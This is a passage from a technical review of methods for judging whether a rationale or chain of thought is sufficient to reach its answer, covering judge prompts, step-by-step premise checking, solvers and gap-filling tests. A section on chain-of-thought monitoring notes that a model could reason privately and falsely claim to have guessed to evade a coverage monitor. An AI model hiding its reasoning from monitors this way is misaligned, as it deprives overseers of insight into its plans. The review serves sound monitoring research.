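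Liu, Feng and Chang (2024), in *Casa*, consider these labels too noisy to use for testing. They point out that Krippendorff's alpha drops to 0.14 on the 32% of arguments that at least one annotator called insufficient. Part of this drop is an artefact of leaving out every argument that all three annotators judged sufficient. Most of the remaining labels are then "insufficient", which raises the agreement expected by chance. The published figures imply that the annotators were unanimous on nearly 60% of the flagged arguments but split on the other 40% or so, where a judge would be most useful.

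Stab and Gurevych then trained a small neural network on the labels. It classified 84.3% of the arguments correctly, compared with 66.2% for calling everything sufficient and 91.1% for one annotator measured against another. It caught 78% of the insufficient arguments and wrongly flagged roughly one in eight sufficient ones. Some of this success came from words such as "example", "my" and "friend", which were among the best clues to an insufficient argument because students often generalise from one personal experience. But the network relied too much on such clues. Of the 41 sufficient arguments it misjudged in every run, 35 included examples as evidence.

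Liu and colleagues used a language model without training it on labels. Their method, CASA, estimates Pearl's probability of sufficiency by looking for counterexamples. One of their example arguments is "You shouldn't trust Donald's views about politics. He's an alcoholic." The model first describes situations where the premise and conclusion are both false, such as one where Donald is sober and bases his views on extensive research. It then rewrites each situation to make the premise true, so that Donald is an alcoholic but has still done the research. A separate model checks whether the conclusion now holds. The method does this for three situations and takes the majority answer.

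CASA was tested on arguments that other people had already labelled as sound or fallacious, and the fallacies were checked by hand to confirm that they were cases of insufficiency. On 200 examples of informal reasoning, it was right 79% of the time, against 70% for asking the same model directly. On 106 arguments from articles about climate change, the figures were 68% and 52%. These gains look less impressive because about 72% of the arguments in each set were fallacious, so calling every argument insufficient would have beaten CASA on the climate set. The models were small ones from 2023, so we can't infer much about current models from their poor results with a direct question.

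### Scoring coverage from 0 to 4

The nearest thing to a ready-made sufficiency judge comes from Emmons and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind. They wanted to know whether people could detect a model's harmful plans by reading its chain of thought, which is possible only if the plans are there. Their judge decides whether the person who set the task could follow the chain of thought to the model's final answer without adding any non-trivial step. It sees the question, the chain of thought and the answer, and its prompt includes a scoring guide with worked examples. The examples all concern a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, whose hypotenuse is 5:

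| Coverage | Reasoning present | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of it | Gibberish |
| 1 | A few relevant concepts and steps | (none given) |
| 2 | Some, but several important parts are missing | "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" |
| 3 | Most, but not all | The full arithmetic from 3² + 4² to 5, without mention of Pythagoras's theorem |
| 4 | All of it | The same arithmetic, with the theorem named |

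Whether the example that scores 3 is sufficient depends on the reader. Anyone who has learned the theorem will recognise it from the squares, but a child who hasn't won't know why the squares are there. The score measures how much is missing, whereas sufficiency depends on whether the missing part matters to the reader. The gapped dose rationale has one of its two rules and mentions the kidneys, so a judge could reasonably give it a 2 or a 3, even though the patient would still get double the dose.

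Another example shows a bigger difference between coverage and sufficiency. The chain of thought correctly derives 5, then rejects it, invokes a nonexistent "Newton's law of triangles" and arrives at 2.92. If the model still answers 5, the coverage score is 4, because the necessary reasoning is in the text. This makes sense for monitoring, since a person looking for the reasoning behind the answer can find it. But a reader who follows the text to its end will get 2.92, so the rationale isn't sufficient for 5.

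Emmons and colleagues score only chains of thought from difficult tasks that the model got right. A model may not need to write out its reasoning on an easy task, so the text could be an afterthought. If the model got the task wrong, it may have been confused, and a low score would then partly reflect limited ability rather than a lack of openness.

The restriction to correct answers is a problem for a general sufficiency judge, because users often don't know whether an answer is right and would benefit most from a judge that can detect a bad rationale for a wrong one. The prompt also describes the restriction, which implies that every answer is correct. This may encourage gap-filling, because an answer's being correct is a reason to assume that the missing step exists.

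They also make an exception for guesses. A chain of thought gets a 4 if it states that the model picked its answer to a multiple-choice question at random. This honestly describes how the model chose, so penalising it would raise a false alarm about hidden reasoning. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit the exception by reasoning privately and claiming to have guessed, and they recommend checking that declared guesses are rare. Anyone who borrows the prompt to test sufficiency should delete the exception, because "I guessed C" is not a sufficient rationale for C.

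### How far to trust the coverage scores

Emmons and colleagues checked the judge in two ways. First, they took a good solution to one chemistry problem, balancing a reaction, and removed larger and larger parts of it by hand. They had decided in advance roughly what each version should score, and revised the prompt until the judge's scores matched. This is a sensible way to develop a prompt, but it isn't an independent test, because the same cases guided the revisions.

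Second, they took chains of thought from difficult benchmarks and used software to delete random paragraphs, an important step or the whole text. Coverage scores fell, as they should. These deletions can show that scores move in the right direction, but not that a particular chain of thought deserves a 2 rather than a 3. Emmons and colleagues report no study comparing the judge's scores with those of a panel of human raters, so we don't know how often people would accept its scores for unedited reasoning.

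They then scored five models on questions from four hard benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and a mathematics competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main judge, and they repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives average coverage as a percentage of the maximum:

| Model | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1% | 97.0% |
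| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 95.3% | 94.0% |

Different sets of scores can produce the same average. Qwen3's 95.3% could mean that about 19% of its chains of thought scored 3 and the rest scored 4 or, more worryingly, that about 5% scored 0 and the rest scored 4. The judge's comments describe some serious lapses, including a Qwen3 chain that seemed to contain a disguised guess at a crucial step and a GPT-OSS chain that never mentioned the final solution.

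The second judge was a check on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own reasoning. The two judges' averages never differ by more than 1.3 points. But both judges are Gemini models, and both put Gemini 2.5 Pro first, so the check can't rule out a shared preference. A judge from another company would have been a better choice.

Judges with similar averages can still disagree on individual cases. In *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025), judges from three developers decided whether a truncated response already contained a complete answer. Agreement between judges was only 78% to 85%, even though this question looks easier than whether a rationale has a gap.

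The judge's ability affects which steps it treats as skippable, as Emmons and colleagues acknowledge. A strong mathematical model may rate a jump of three lines as trivial even if the person who asked the question couldn't follow it. Coverage could therefore rise when a developer switches to a more capable judge, even if the chains of thought haven't changed. This makes scores from different judges hard to compare, and a rising trend could reflect better judges rather than fuller reasoning.

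Later work suggests that the scores respond to real changes in reasoning as well as to deliberate deletions. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS 120B to write shorter chains of thought. They used a newer judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, and calculated a combined score as the square root of coverage times legibility. On graduate-level science questions, this score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200. It also fell on the two other question sets, though by less. Some of the decline may be due to lower legibility, since compressed text is harder to read.

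The high scores from 2025 may not apply to current models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of the company's earlier models. The paper recommends that developers publish a 0 to 4 legibility score from a judge calibrated against human ratings. Coverage isn't among its five proposed measures, but calibrating coverage scores against human ratings in the same way would fill the main gap in their validation.

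### Judging whether retrieved text is enough

A related task has better human data. Many systems search a collection of documents and give the results to a language model before it answers a question. If the answer is wrong, the developer wants to know whether the search missed the necessary information or the model failed to use it.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, built a judge to separate these cases. They call retrieved text sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. People labelled 115 question-text pairs, and many of the insufficient texts were on the right topic, which made them hard to spot. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of the labels when its prompt contained one worked example and 87% when it didn't.

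The published rates imply that the better version made eight mistakes, wrongly passing about four of 53 insufficient texts and wrongly failing about four of 62 sufficient ones. This gives a detection rate of about 92%, a false-alarm rate of about 6% and a kappa of 0.86. With only 115 items, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%, and the benefit of the worked example amounts to seven items.

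This result is encouraging, but the task differs from judging a rationale. Joren and colleagues don't show the judge an answer, and any plausible answer will do, whereas a rationale has to lead to one particular answer. The gapped dose rationale might pass their test, because a judge could conclude that 1,200 mg is a plausible dose.

Retrieved text also doesn't have to contain any reasoning. It counts as sufficient if it contains the necessary facts, even if the reader has to combine several of them. By that standard, a list of axioms would be sufficient for any theorem that follows from them, although few readers could find the proof.

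The two tasks are otherwise alike. In both, false statements don't make a text insufficient, and the judge shouldn't make connections that the text doesn't support. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) ran the same kind of judge with GPT-4o on 11 sets of questions. They first removed the questions GPT-4o could answer without any text, which is a good precaution against gap-filling. Accuracy ranged from 59% to 88% and was lowest on questions that required long chains of facts and on open-ended questions about Reddit posts.

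Some of these may be labeling errors. Many of the insufficient texts were made by deleting a supporting passage or sentence, and they were labeled on the assumption that the remaining text doesn't support an answer. One question asked for something that teachers are at high risk of. The deleted sentence was about burnout, but the remaining text still described occupational stress as a hazard of teaching. The text is labeled "insufficient", but many people would disagree with that label.

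Jain and Garimella also found that a model often gives conflicting verdicts when asked about the same text twice. In one case, the question was how much Metallica earned from its 2004 tour, and according to the text, the band's earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. The verdict was "sufficient" in one run and "insufficient" in another, on the reasonable ground that the figure covered all of the band's earnings. The share of items with conflicting verdicts rose sharply from one run to two and levelled off after four, so a single verdict on a borderline case is weak evidence.

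### Designing the judge's prompt

These studies differ in what the judge sees and what it has to return. They rarely change one feature at a time, so readers must partly infer the effect of each choice.

The hardest choice is whether to show the judge the answer. A judge that sees it may work backwards and fill gaps in the rationale, but without it the judge can't check whether the rationale leads there. Emmons and colleagues show the answer and Joren and colleagues hide it, but neither group tested the same judge with and without the answer. One compromise is to ask the judge what answer the rationale leads to before revealing the actual answer for comparison. This amounts to a small re-derivation test, so it has the same problem with rationales that state their own answers.

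The prompt should also describe the intended reader. Emmons and colleagues have the judge infer the user's expertise from the question, but a chemistry professor and a first-year student can type the same question. Their prompt is also inconsistent about how much the reader may add. One instruction requires that the reader be able to reach the answer without "any additional reasoning", but another requires the rationale to include only the non-trivial steps. A list of what the reader knows would be clearer.

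Telling a judge which inferences it may make can change its verdicts a great deal. Jain and Garimella's judge scored 58% on a benchmark called FaithEval when it could accept reasonable inferences, and 90% when they required explicit statements instead. That gain overstates the improvement because every FaithEval text they used was insufficient. The score measures only how often the judge detected insufficiency, and a judge that failed every text would score 100%. The stricter wording also raised accuracy from 70% to 84% on a second benchmark, which mixed sufficient and insufficient texts. The right level of strictness depends on the reader, so evaluators should choose it before anyone sees the results.

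A prompt also has to separate sufficiency from truth. The judge in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) decides whether a response contains enough correct information to infer the answer, and it checks correctness against a reference text. This helps find responses that are both true and complete. But the judge would reject the dose rationale with the false premise, and its verdict alone wouldn't show whether a premise was missing or false. To test only sufficiency, the prompt should tell the judge to accept the rationale's statements as true.

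The output can be binary or graded. A yes-or-no verdict depends on how large a gap the model accepts, and users can't see or adjust that threshold. With a graded score, users can set the threshold later, and the score can show gradual changes such as the decline that Anwar and colleagues measured. But a 3 can mean either a harmless omission or one that makes the rationale insufficient. A better scale would reserve the top scores for rationales from which the intended reader can reach the answer, and use the lower scores to show how much is missing.

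Binary verdicts do make it easier to correct for the judge's errors. If people label a sample of the rationales, they can estimate the judge's detection rate and false-alarm rate and then work out how many rationales in a larger batch are really insufficient:

true share insufficient = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For example, suppose a judge with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 17% of a batch. The true share is about (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version for retrieved text and also tracks the uncertainty in each estimate. Its method allows the judge's errors about the text to depend on whether the system's answer was correct, because preliminary analyses didn't support assuming independence. The correction applies only to the batch as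 a whole and can't identify which verdicts are wrong.

Asking what is missing is perhaps the most useful addition. Jain and Garimella had a small model answer this question five times for each text and picked the reply most similar to the others. GPT-4o then checked whether the information named in that reply was absent. Compared with asking for a direct verdict, this raised accuracy on nine of the 11 sets, in one case from 64% to 79%. The two exceptions were the benchmarks that needed the stricter wording. Some of the gain may have come from asking five times rather than from changing the question, since the direct judge had only one attempt.

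The check matters because a model that has to name something missing will often find something, even if it is unimportant. On some sets, the check corrected more than a third of the errors left by the first step. A named gap is easier for a person to assess than a bare "insufficient", and writers can act on it. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 revise student arguments in response to CASA's objections, annotators judged the revision more sufficient in 58% of cases and the original in 7%.

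For the dose rationales, the prompt might read: "The reader can do arithmetic and knows the patient's weight and kidney function, but knows nothing about this drug. Accept everything in the rationale as true. What else, if anything, must the reader know to reach the stated answer?" For the gapped rationale, the correct reply is how much poor kidney function reduces the dose. For the complete and false-premise rationales, it is "nothing". If the judge replies that the reader must also know whether the drug has a maximum dose, the prompt should add that the reader can assume no other rules apply.

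## Checking each step against its stated premises

A checker can also split a rationale into steps, find the premises that each step relies on, and test whether those premises are enough for that step.

### The procedure

Here is the complete dose rationale with its arithmetic written out. The question supplies the patient's weight (80 kg) and poor kidney function.

| Step | Text | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
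| 1 | The dose is 15 mg per kilogram | Nothing earlier |
| 2 | That makes 1,200 mg | Step 1, the patient's weight |
| 3 | Patients with poor kidney function get half | Nothing earlier |
| 4 | The dose is 600 mg | Steps 2 and 3, the patient's kidney function |

Splitting the text produces the rows, and linking each step to its premises fills in the last column. The checker then tests whether each step follows from its premises, for example whether 15 mg per kilogram and a weight of 80 kg give 1,200 mg. Finally, it works backwards from the answer to see whether an unbroken chain of steps that passed connects it to the question and the stated rules.

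The gapped rationale omits step 3, so step 4 relies only on the 1,200 mg and the patient's poor kidney function. The 600 mg doesn't follow from those two premises, so the check fails at step 4 and the writer knows where to look for the gap.

Steps 1 and 3 rely on nothing earlier because they are the premises of the argument. A sufficiency check should accept them as given.

Splitting a rationale into steps takes judgment. The sentence "Halving this for poor kidney function gives 600 mg" contains both a rule and a calculation. If the checker treats it as one step, the step looks unsupported because none of the premises contain the halving rule, even though the rationale states it. If the checker separates the two, the rule counts as a premise and supports the calculation.

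### When one unsupported step matters

On the strict definition, a rationale is insufficient if any step on its route to the answer is unsupported, unless the text contains another route. A rationale with 19 of 20 steps supported can therefore fail despite an average score of 95%. An unsupported remark doesn't matter if the answer doesn't depend on it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a method that accounts for this. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, first labels each step as true or not. The method then keeps only the true steps that add something new and checks whether they form a complete path to the conclusion.

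On the weaker definition, whether a rationale with a faulty step is still sufficient depends on whether its other reasons rely on that step. In the pneumonia case, the fever, cough and crackling sounds each support the diagnosis separately, so they may still be enough if the rationale also mentions a recent flight that turns out to be irrelevant.

When each step depends on the one before, uncertainty accumulates. Suppose that a patient's symptoms make pneumonia 90% likely, that 90% of such pneumonias are bacterial, and that a certain antibiotic works in 90% of the bacterial cases. The chance that all three hold is only 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the conclusion needs 90% support, a checker that only tests whether each step meets that standard will wrongly pass this rationale.

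The checker's own mistakes accumulate too. If it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, it will reject about a third of sound 20-step rationales.

### Linking steps in mathematical solutions

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, tested whether language models can link each step of a solution to its premises. They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it, counting the question as step 0. They had Llama 3.1 8B write solutions to school and competition problems, and used a stronger model, o1-preview, to produce reference links. Two of the researchers checked 71 of these annotations by hand and disagreed with four.

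The three best models found between 89% and 98% of the reference links, depending on the model and the problem set. They also added a fair number of unnecessary links, but an extra premise does little harm, whereas a missing one can make a sound step look unsupported. Asking for all of a step's premises at once worked better than asking about each earlier step separately, which tended to make models include steps that mattered only indirectly.

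The researchers then had models check each step while seeing only its premises, instead of the whole solution so far. On school problems, this raised GPT-4o's average accuracy at classifying steps from 69% to 80%. The models had too often called a step correct when they saw all the earlier steps.

The narrower view also caused false alarms. On correct solutions to competition problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 92%, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 96% to 78%. A correct rationale with many steps would be unlikely to pass a checker that makes this many errors.

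Mukherjee and colleagues also compared naturally flawed solutions with correct ones into which they had inserted errors. On school problems, GPT-4o classified 87% of steps correctly in solutions with inserted errors but only 65% in naturally flawed ones. Most tests of sufficiency judges use inserted gaps, so their results may overstate the judges' accuracy.

The method needs two changes before it can test sufficiency. The first is to pass steps it labels "accumulation errors", which are valid but rely on an incorrect step. In the false-premise dose rationale, the calculations would get this label because the rule about 10 mg per kilogram is wrong, but a sufficiency check needs to flag only steps that don't follow from their premises.

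Second, the definition assumes that some set of earlier steps is enough. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which tells the model that the step "should be fully verifiable" from the premises it picks and asks only for a list of those premises, so the model cannot reply that the earlier steps are not enough. A later check may still find the gap, but the prompt would be better if it allowed "none of these are enough" as an answer.

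### Checking steps against documents

Some questions require a reader to connect facts from several documents. For these, *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) reduces each reasoning step to a triple of two things and the relation between them, such as "Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw". A separate model, the verifier, checks that the documents support the triple and that it connects to the earlier steps. If a step fails, the verifier explains the problem and suggests a correction before the model answering the question continues.

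Across three sets of questions and five models, the verifier raised answer accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points, to 85.6%. When the models checked their own steps instead, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. This supports using a separate checker, but the verifier also had specialised training on 11,500 examples, which the self-checking models lacked.

Some of the gain in answer accuracy came from the verifier's advice on what to write next. Llama 3.1 8B reached 77.9% when the verifier only explained what was wrong and 85.4% when it only advised what to write next. A verifier that supplies the missing fact can greatly improve the answer without showing that it can judge the original rationale, so answer accuracy doesn't measure how often the verifier detects errors.

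Kwon and colleagues also looked for gaps in the benchmarks. They had a language model extract triples from the supporting documents, then searched these for a path from the question to the answer. They found no complete path for 3% to 14% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Some of these failures may be extraction errors, but others suggest that the supposedly complete evidence was insufficient.

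In a smaller test, they removed one necessary document per question and trained the verifier to write a search query when evidence was missing. Accuracy was 45% without the search and 86% with it. Every question in this test lacked a document, so we don't know how often the verifier would search when it already had enough evidence.

### Translating steps into logic

A checker can translate a step and its premises into logical formulas and give them to a solver, instead of asking a language model whether the step follows. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The solver tests the step by looking for a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the conclusion follows.

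*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies this to chains of thought. In one example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". A language model translates the step, and the solver finds that the earlier facts neither prove nor contradict it, because none of them connects birth years with ages. The language model then proposes the missing premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. With this premise added, the solver confirms the step.

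The system can take such premises from the question, from source documents or from common sense. It discards any that contradict what it has already established, and a second language model can check whether the rest are acceptable. If the system finds no suitable premise, it marks the step as ungrounded.

When the solver confirms a step, the conclusion formula cannot be false if the premise formulas are true. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that the formulas mean the same as the original sentences or that the premises are true.

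Their own example shows how a translation can lose a premise. They write that if the step had been "Charlie is at most 15", the system would have found a contradiction. But the formula only limits Charlie's age to at most 18, and an age of 14 satisfies both limits, so the solver would find no contradiction. People see one because they also know that someone born in 2005 was at least 17 in 2023, which the translation left out.

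A translation can also add a premise. Suppose a model translates "the dose is 15 mg per kilogram" as a rule for every patient, and "patients with poor kidney function get half" as a separate rule. The two rules contradict each other for our patient, because one gives 1,200 mg and the other gives 600 mg. To avoid this, the translator has to treat the halving rule as an adjustment to the standard dose, and perhaps add that no other adjustments apply. Any reader would understand the text this way, but it is still an interpretation, and the solver can't check whether it is correct.

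*LogicTrack* (2026) requires the model that writes the reasoning to list the facts behind each step and explain how they lead to the conclusion. A solver checks whether the conclusion follows, and a language model judges whether the explanation is grounded. The checker therefore doesn't have to guess the links afterwards, although the language model can still accept an unfounded explanation.

Solvers can also accept leaps that no human reader could follow. *Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language* (2026) treats a written proof as a list of gaps for a trusted program to close. A more powerful program can close larger gaps, so the proof needs less explanation. If the program can't close a gap, either the step doesn't follow or the program failed to find the proof. *ProofGap* (2026) collects gaps like these from written solutions, but it tests whether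 models can close them, not whether they can detect invalid steps.

### Tests with known answers

In formal settings, researchers can remove a premise and be certain that the rest are insufficient. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) did this in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* with SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary of more than 350,000 axioms. Axioms are basic statements about how concepts relate, such as "every graduate is a student." OWL is the formal language for such vocabularies.

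The researchers chose conclusions that needed long chains of axioms and made incomplete sets by removing one to four axioms from each proof. They wrote the sets in ordinary English and asked OpenAI's o4-mini whether each was enough to prove the conclusion. Half of the sets were complete. The model's F1 score was about 0.93, however many axioms were missing. F1 combines the share of a model's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

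Here "positive" meant complete, so the F1 score doesn't directly give the detection rate for incomplete sets. With equal numbers of complete and incomplete sets, an F1 of 0.93 could mean a detection rate anywhere from about 85% to 100%. A model that called every set complete would score 0.67.

This is one of the most direct tests of whether a model can recognise missing premises, and o4-mini did well, even though the conclusions were real medical facts and it could have relied on what it already knew. But it was the only model in this part of the study, and many of the proofs were probably simple chains (A is a kind of B, B is a kind of C), where a missing link is easy to spot. Although o4-mini could often tell that something was missing, it became worse at picking out the remaining relevant axioms as more were removed, with its score falling by up to 38%.

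*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) used abstract symbols, so models couldn't rely on knowledge about the world. In one task, which is close to premise linking, models received a list of equations and a proof that didn't cite them. For each step, they had to name the equations that justified it, or return an empty list if none did. A program checked their replies. Half of the 200 proofs contained an error.

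Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 98% of the steps correctly, but it judged every step correctly in only 79% of the proofs. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 99% and 94%. The proofs averaged about 20 steps, so if Gemini's errors had been independent, it would have judged every step correctly in only about two-thirds of them. The actual share was higher, so its errors must have been concentrated in certain proofs. Even so, a step-level score can make a checker look much more reliable than it is on whole rationales.

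In another task, each line of a proof listed the earlier lines it relied on. The researchers corrupted 53 of 300 proofs, for example by reversing the conclusion of a step. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged all 53 and located the error in 88% of them. GPT-5.2 flagged 91% and located the error in 64%, but it also rejected 12% of the sound proofs. An older model, DeepSeek-V3, flagged all 53, but only because it rejected every proof. These results mostly concern false steps, which may be easier to spot than plausible steps that lack a premise.

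In a gap-filling task, which seems closer to a test of sufficiency, models had to supply missing steps or declare that the gap could not be filled. Only seven of the 200 gaps were unfillable, so a model that never declared a gap unfillable could still score 96.5%. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that models recognise unfillable gaps.

The study also gives a good reason to check steps separately, because a model can miss an error while writing a long proof and recognise it when shown only that step. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took individual steps from proofs that models had written and asked the same models whether each one followed. The models often rejected their own steps. The researchers report a nearly 40% chance that a GPT-5.2 proof contains a step the model itself rejects, but they read this figure from an index with a logarithmic scale. Their formula converts it to a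 probability of about 20%, compared with more than half for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Correct answers with invalid derivations

A correct answer is weak evidence that the steps leading to it are valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studies small language models trained on artificial math problems, where a program can determine which quantities each step should use. The training solutions were all valid and needed at most 15 operations. Among the models' correct answers to new problems, 0.5% had invalid derivations when the problem needed 15 operations, and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) did when it needed 23.

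Just over half of those 750 derivations had no errors in format or arithmetic. Nearly all of these failed because a step used the wrong quantities, which a checker could find only by comparing the derivation with the problem.

The program's rules differ from the definition of sufficiency, so the 31.6% isn't the share of insufficient rationales. In one problem, each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in each salt marsh. The correct step adds a manatee's salivary glands to its other organs. The program would reject a step that used the number of manatees instead, even though a reader could justify the substitution because the two numbers are equal. The program ignores which operation a step uses, so it could pass a step that multiplies where it should add. It also failed 352 of the 750 derivations because it couldn't parse them.

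In another experiment, the researchers trained models on derivations taken from unrelated problems. These models still correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range, mostly short ones, but their derivations were never valid. The models had only 124 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems. But the results show why a developer can't assume that a rationale is sound because its answer is right.

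### Why ordinary prose is harder

In all of these formal tests, someone has specified exactly what a solution may assume. The manatee problem never states that a manatee's organs are its salivary glands plus its ilea (parts of the intestine), but a solution can use this fact because it is in the records of the program that generated the problem. Nobody has a list of permitted assumptions for a doctor's note or a legal opinion.

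Feng and colleagues' results show how much this matters. They ran their system on chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Sonnet about logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law. The table shows the share that passed:

| | Logic puzzles | Biomedical questions | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| With added premises | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Without added premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |

Without added premises, almost no rationales passed, although the model's answers were right 76% to 81% of the time. Many rationales must have relied on facts in the question or the source documents, or on common knowledge such as how to work out someone's age, so the low pass rate doesn't mean that nearly all of them were insufficient.

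The system could add premises missing from the rationale, so the higher pass rates don't measure sufficiency either. A model judge rated 84% to 93% of the added commonsense premises as acceptable, but a reader might not know a premise even if it is acceptable.

Because the system lists the premises it added, a person can still separate those the intended reader already knows from those the rationale should have stated.

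## Whether judges notice missing or invented premises

Researchers can test for gap-filling even when a judge doesn't list the premises it added. They delete something the text needs, or insert or alter something, and check whether the judge objects. A sufficiency judge should object to a deletion if the reader can no longer reach the answer, but it should accept an invented premise if the answer follows from it, as with the false-premise dose rationale. Most of these experiments give the judge a task slightly different from judging sufficiency, so a verdict scored as a mistake isn't always a mistake about sufficiency.

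### A proof that skips a rule

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, describe a clear case of gap-filling. They asked language models to prove a conclusion from a list of facts and rules, citing the facts, rules or earlier steps behind each new step. Rule 5 in one puzzle has the form "if Operational and Dispensers, then Controlled", where each capitalized word stands for a full sentence. The model QwQ-32B cited an earlier step for Operational and a given fact for Dispensers, then concluded Controlled without citing Rule 5. The two cited premises don't entail the conclusion, because neither mentions control. A theorem prover given only the cited premises rejected the step, but the language models acting as judges passed it.

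The judges may have found Rule 5 in the puzzle or just found the conclusion plausible, but either way they accepted an inference that the proof doesn't contain. The puzzle required citations, so this was a mistake by that standard. It is less clearly a mistake about sufficiency, because Rule 5 was part of the question, and the question counts among the premises. A reader could find the right rule and complete the step, which is easy with ten rules and much harder with 61, as in one of the larger puzzles.

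Judges also rejected valid steps. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as the judge, rejected a valid argument by cases: either A or B holds, A rules out an infection, and B rules it out too, so there is no infection. It apparently rejected the step because it combined three premises.

The same model did much better when it only translated each step into formulas and left the verdict to the prover. This method agreed with human annotators on 95% of whole proofs, compared with 71% when the model judged the proofs itself, even though as a judge it had reference proofs to consult. Gemini 3 Pro reached 84% as a judge. The annotators were four of the paper's authors. The figures combine wrongly passed proofs with wrongly rejected ones, so they don't measure how common gap-filling was.

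A judge needs to know which gaps it may fill. Under the prompt in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a judge should flag a suspicious step in a proof if the proof breaks without it and a competent reader couldn't supply the missing justification using only standard methods. By this rule, a judge could fairly pass QwQ-32B's step, since looking up a rule is mechanical. It should flag the gapped dose rationale, because a reader can't use a standard method to work out how much to reduce this drug's dose for poor kidney function.

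### Deleted steps and invented facts

One proof can show that gap-filling happens, but not how often. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested four small models on worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required calculation, and some contained an invented supporting fact. The judge had to decide whether the answer followed. The table shows how often each judge flagged a solution as invalid:

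| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. The three smaller models treated deletions and inventions almost identically, perhaps only because they tend to approve everything. Qwen2.5-3B replied "valid" to 148 of 150 items. The largest model's results are more informative because it flagged inventions about six times as often as deletions. Out of 150 solutions of each kind, it flagged 44 with an invented fact, seven with a deleted step and three that were intact, so its detection rate for deletions was barely above its false-alarm rate.

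Judges were more lenient towards gaps than towards invented support, the opposite of what Madiraju had predicted. The proposed explanation is that a judge can compare an invented claim with the problem, but has to reconstruct the derivation to notice a missing step.

But a solution with a missing step may still be sufficient. Madiraju points out that the judges had to say whether the answer followed, not whether every step was present, so they could rightly pass a solution if the missing step was easy to infer. If a problem says that someone sells 14 items at $3 each, few readers need to see "14 × 3 = 42" written out.

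In another experiment, Madiraju deleted one intermediate value from a chain of thought and had Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest of the four models, continue to the answer. The model still got the right answer 42% of the time when the deleted value came early, 78% when it was in the middle and 98% when it was late. If the deletions in the judging test were similar, many of the damaged solutions were still sufficient for a reader who can do arithmetic.

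A judge of sufficiency should accept invented facts, so the largest model's 29.3% partly measures how often it confused sufficiency with truth. The model reacted to suspicious material but mostly overlooked missing material. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a judge notices than of how well it judges sufficiency.

Models showed a related pattern when they answered questions themselves. One problem gave no prices. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for a total in dollars, the model replied that there was no financial information. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied and answered 42. With a usable premise like this, the four models called the question unanswerable less often, by 8 to 30 percentage points. Madiraju accepts that going along with a questioner's premise is normal cooperation, and the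 answer does follow from it. But the models seem to have looked for missing information mainly when they were stuck, and a judge that is given the answer has less reason to get stuck.

Wrong values were more harmful than missing ones. When an intermediate value was changed instead of deleted, the smallest model's success rates fell to 19%, 23% and 35%, and it flagged the problem only 34% of the time.

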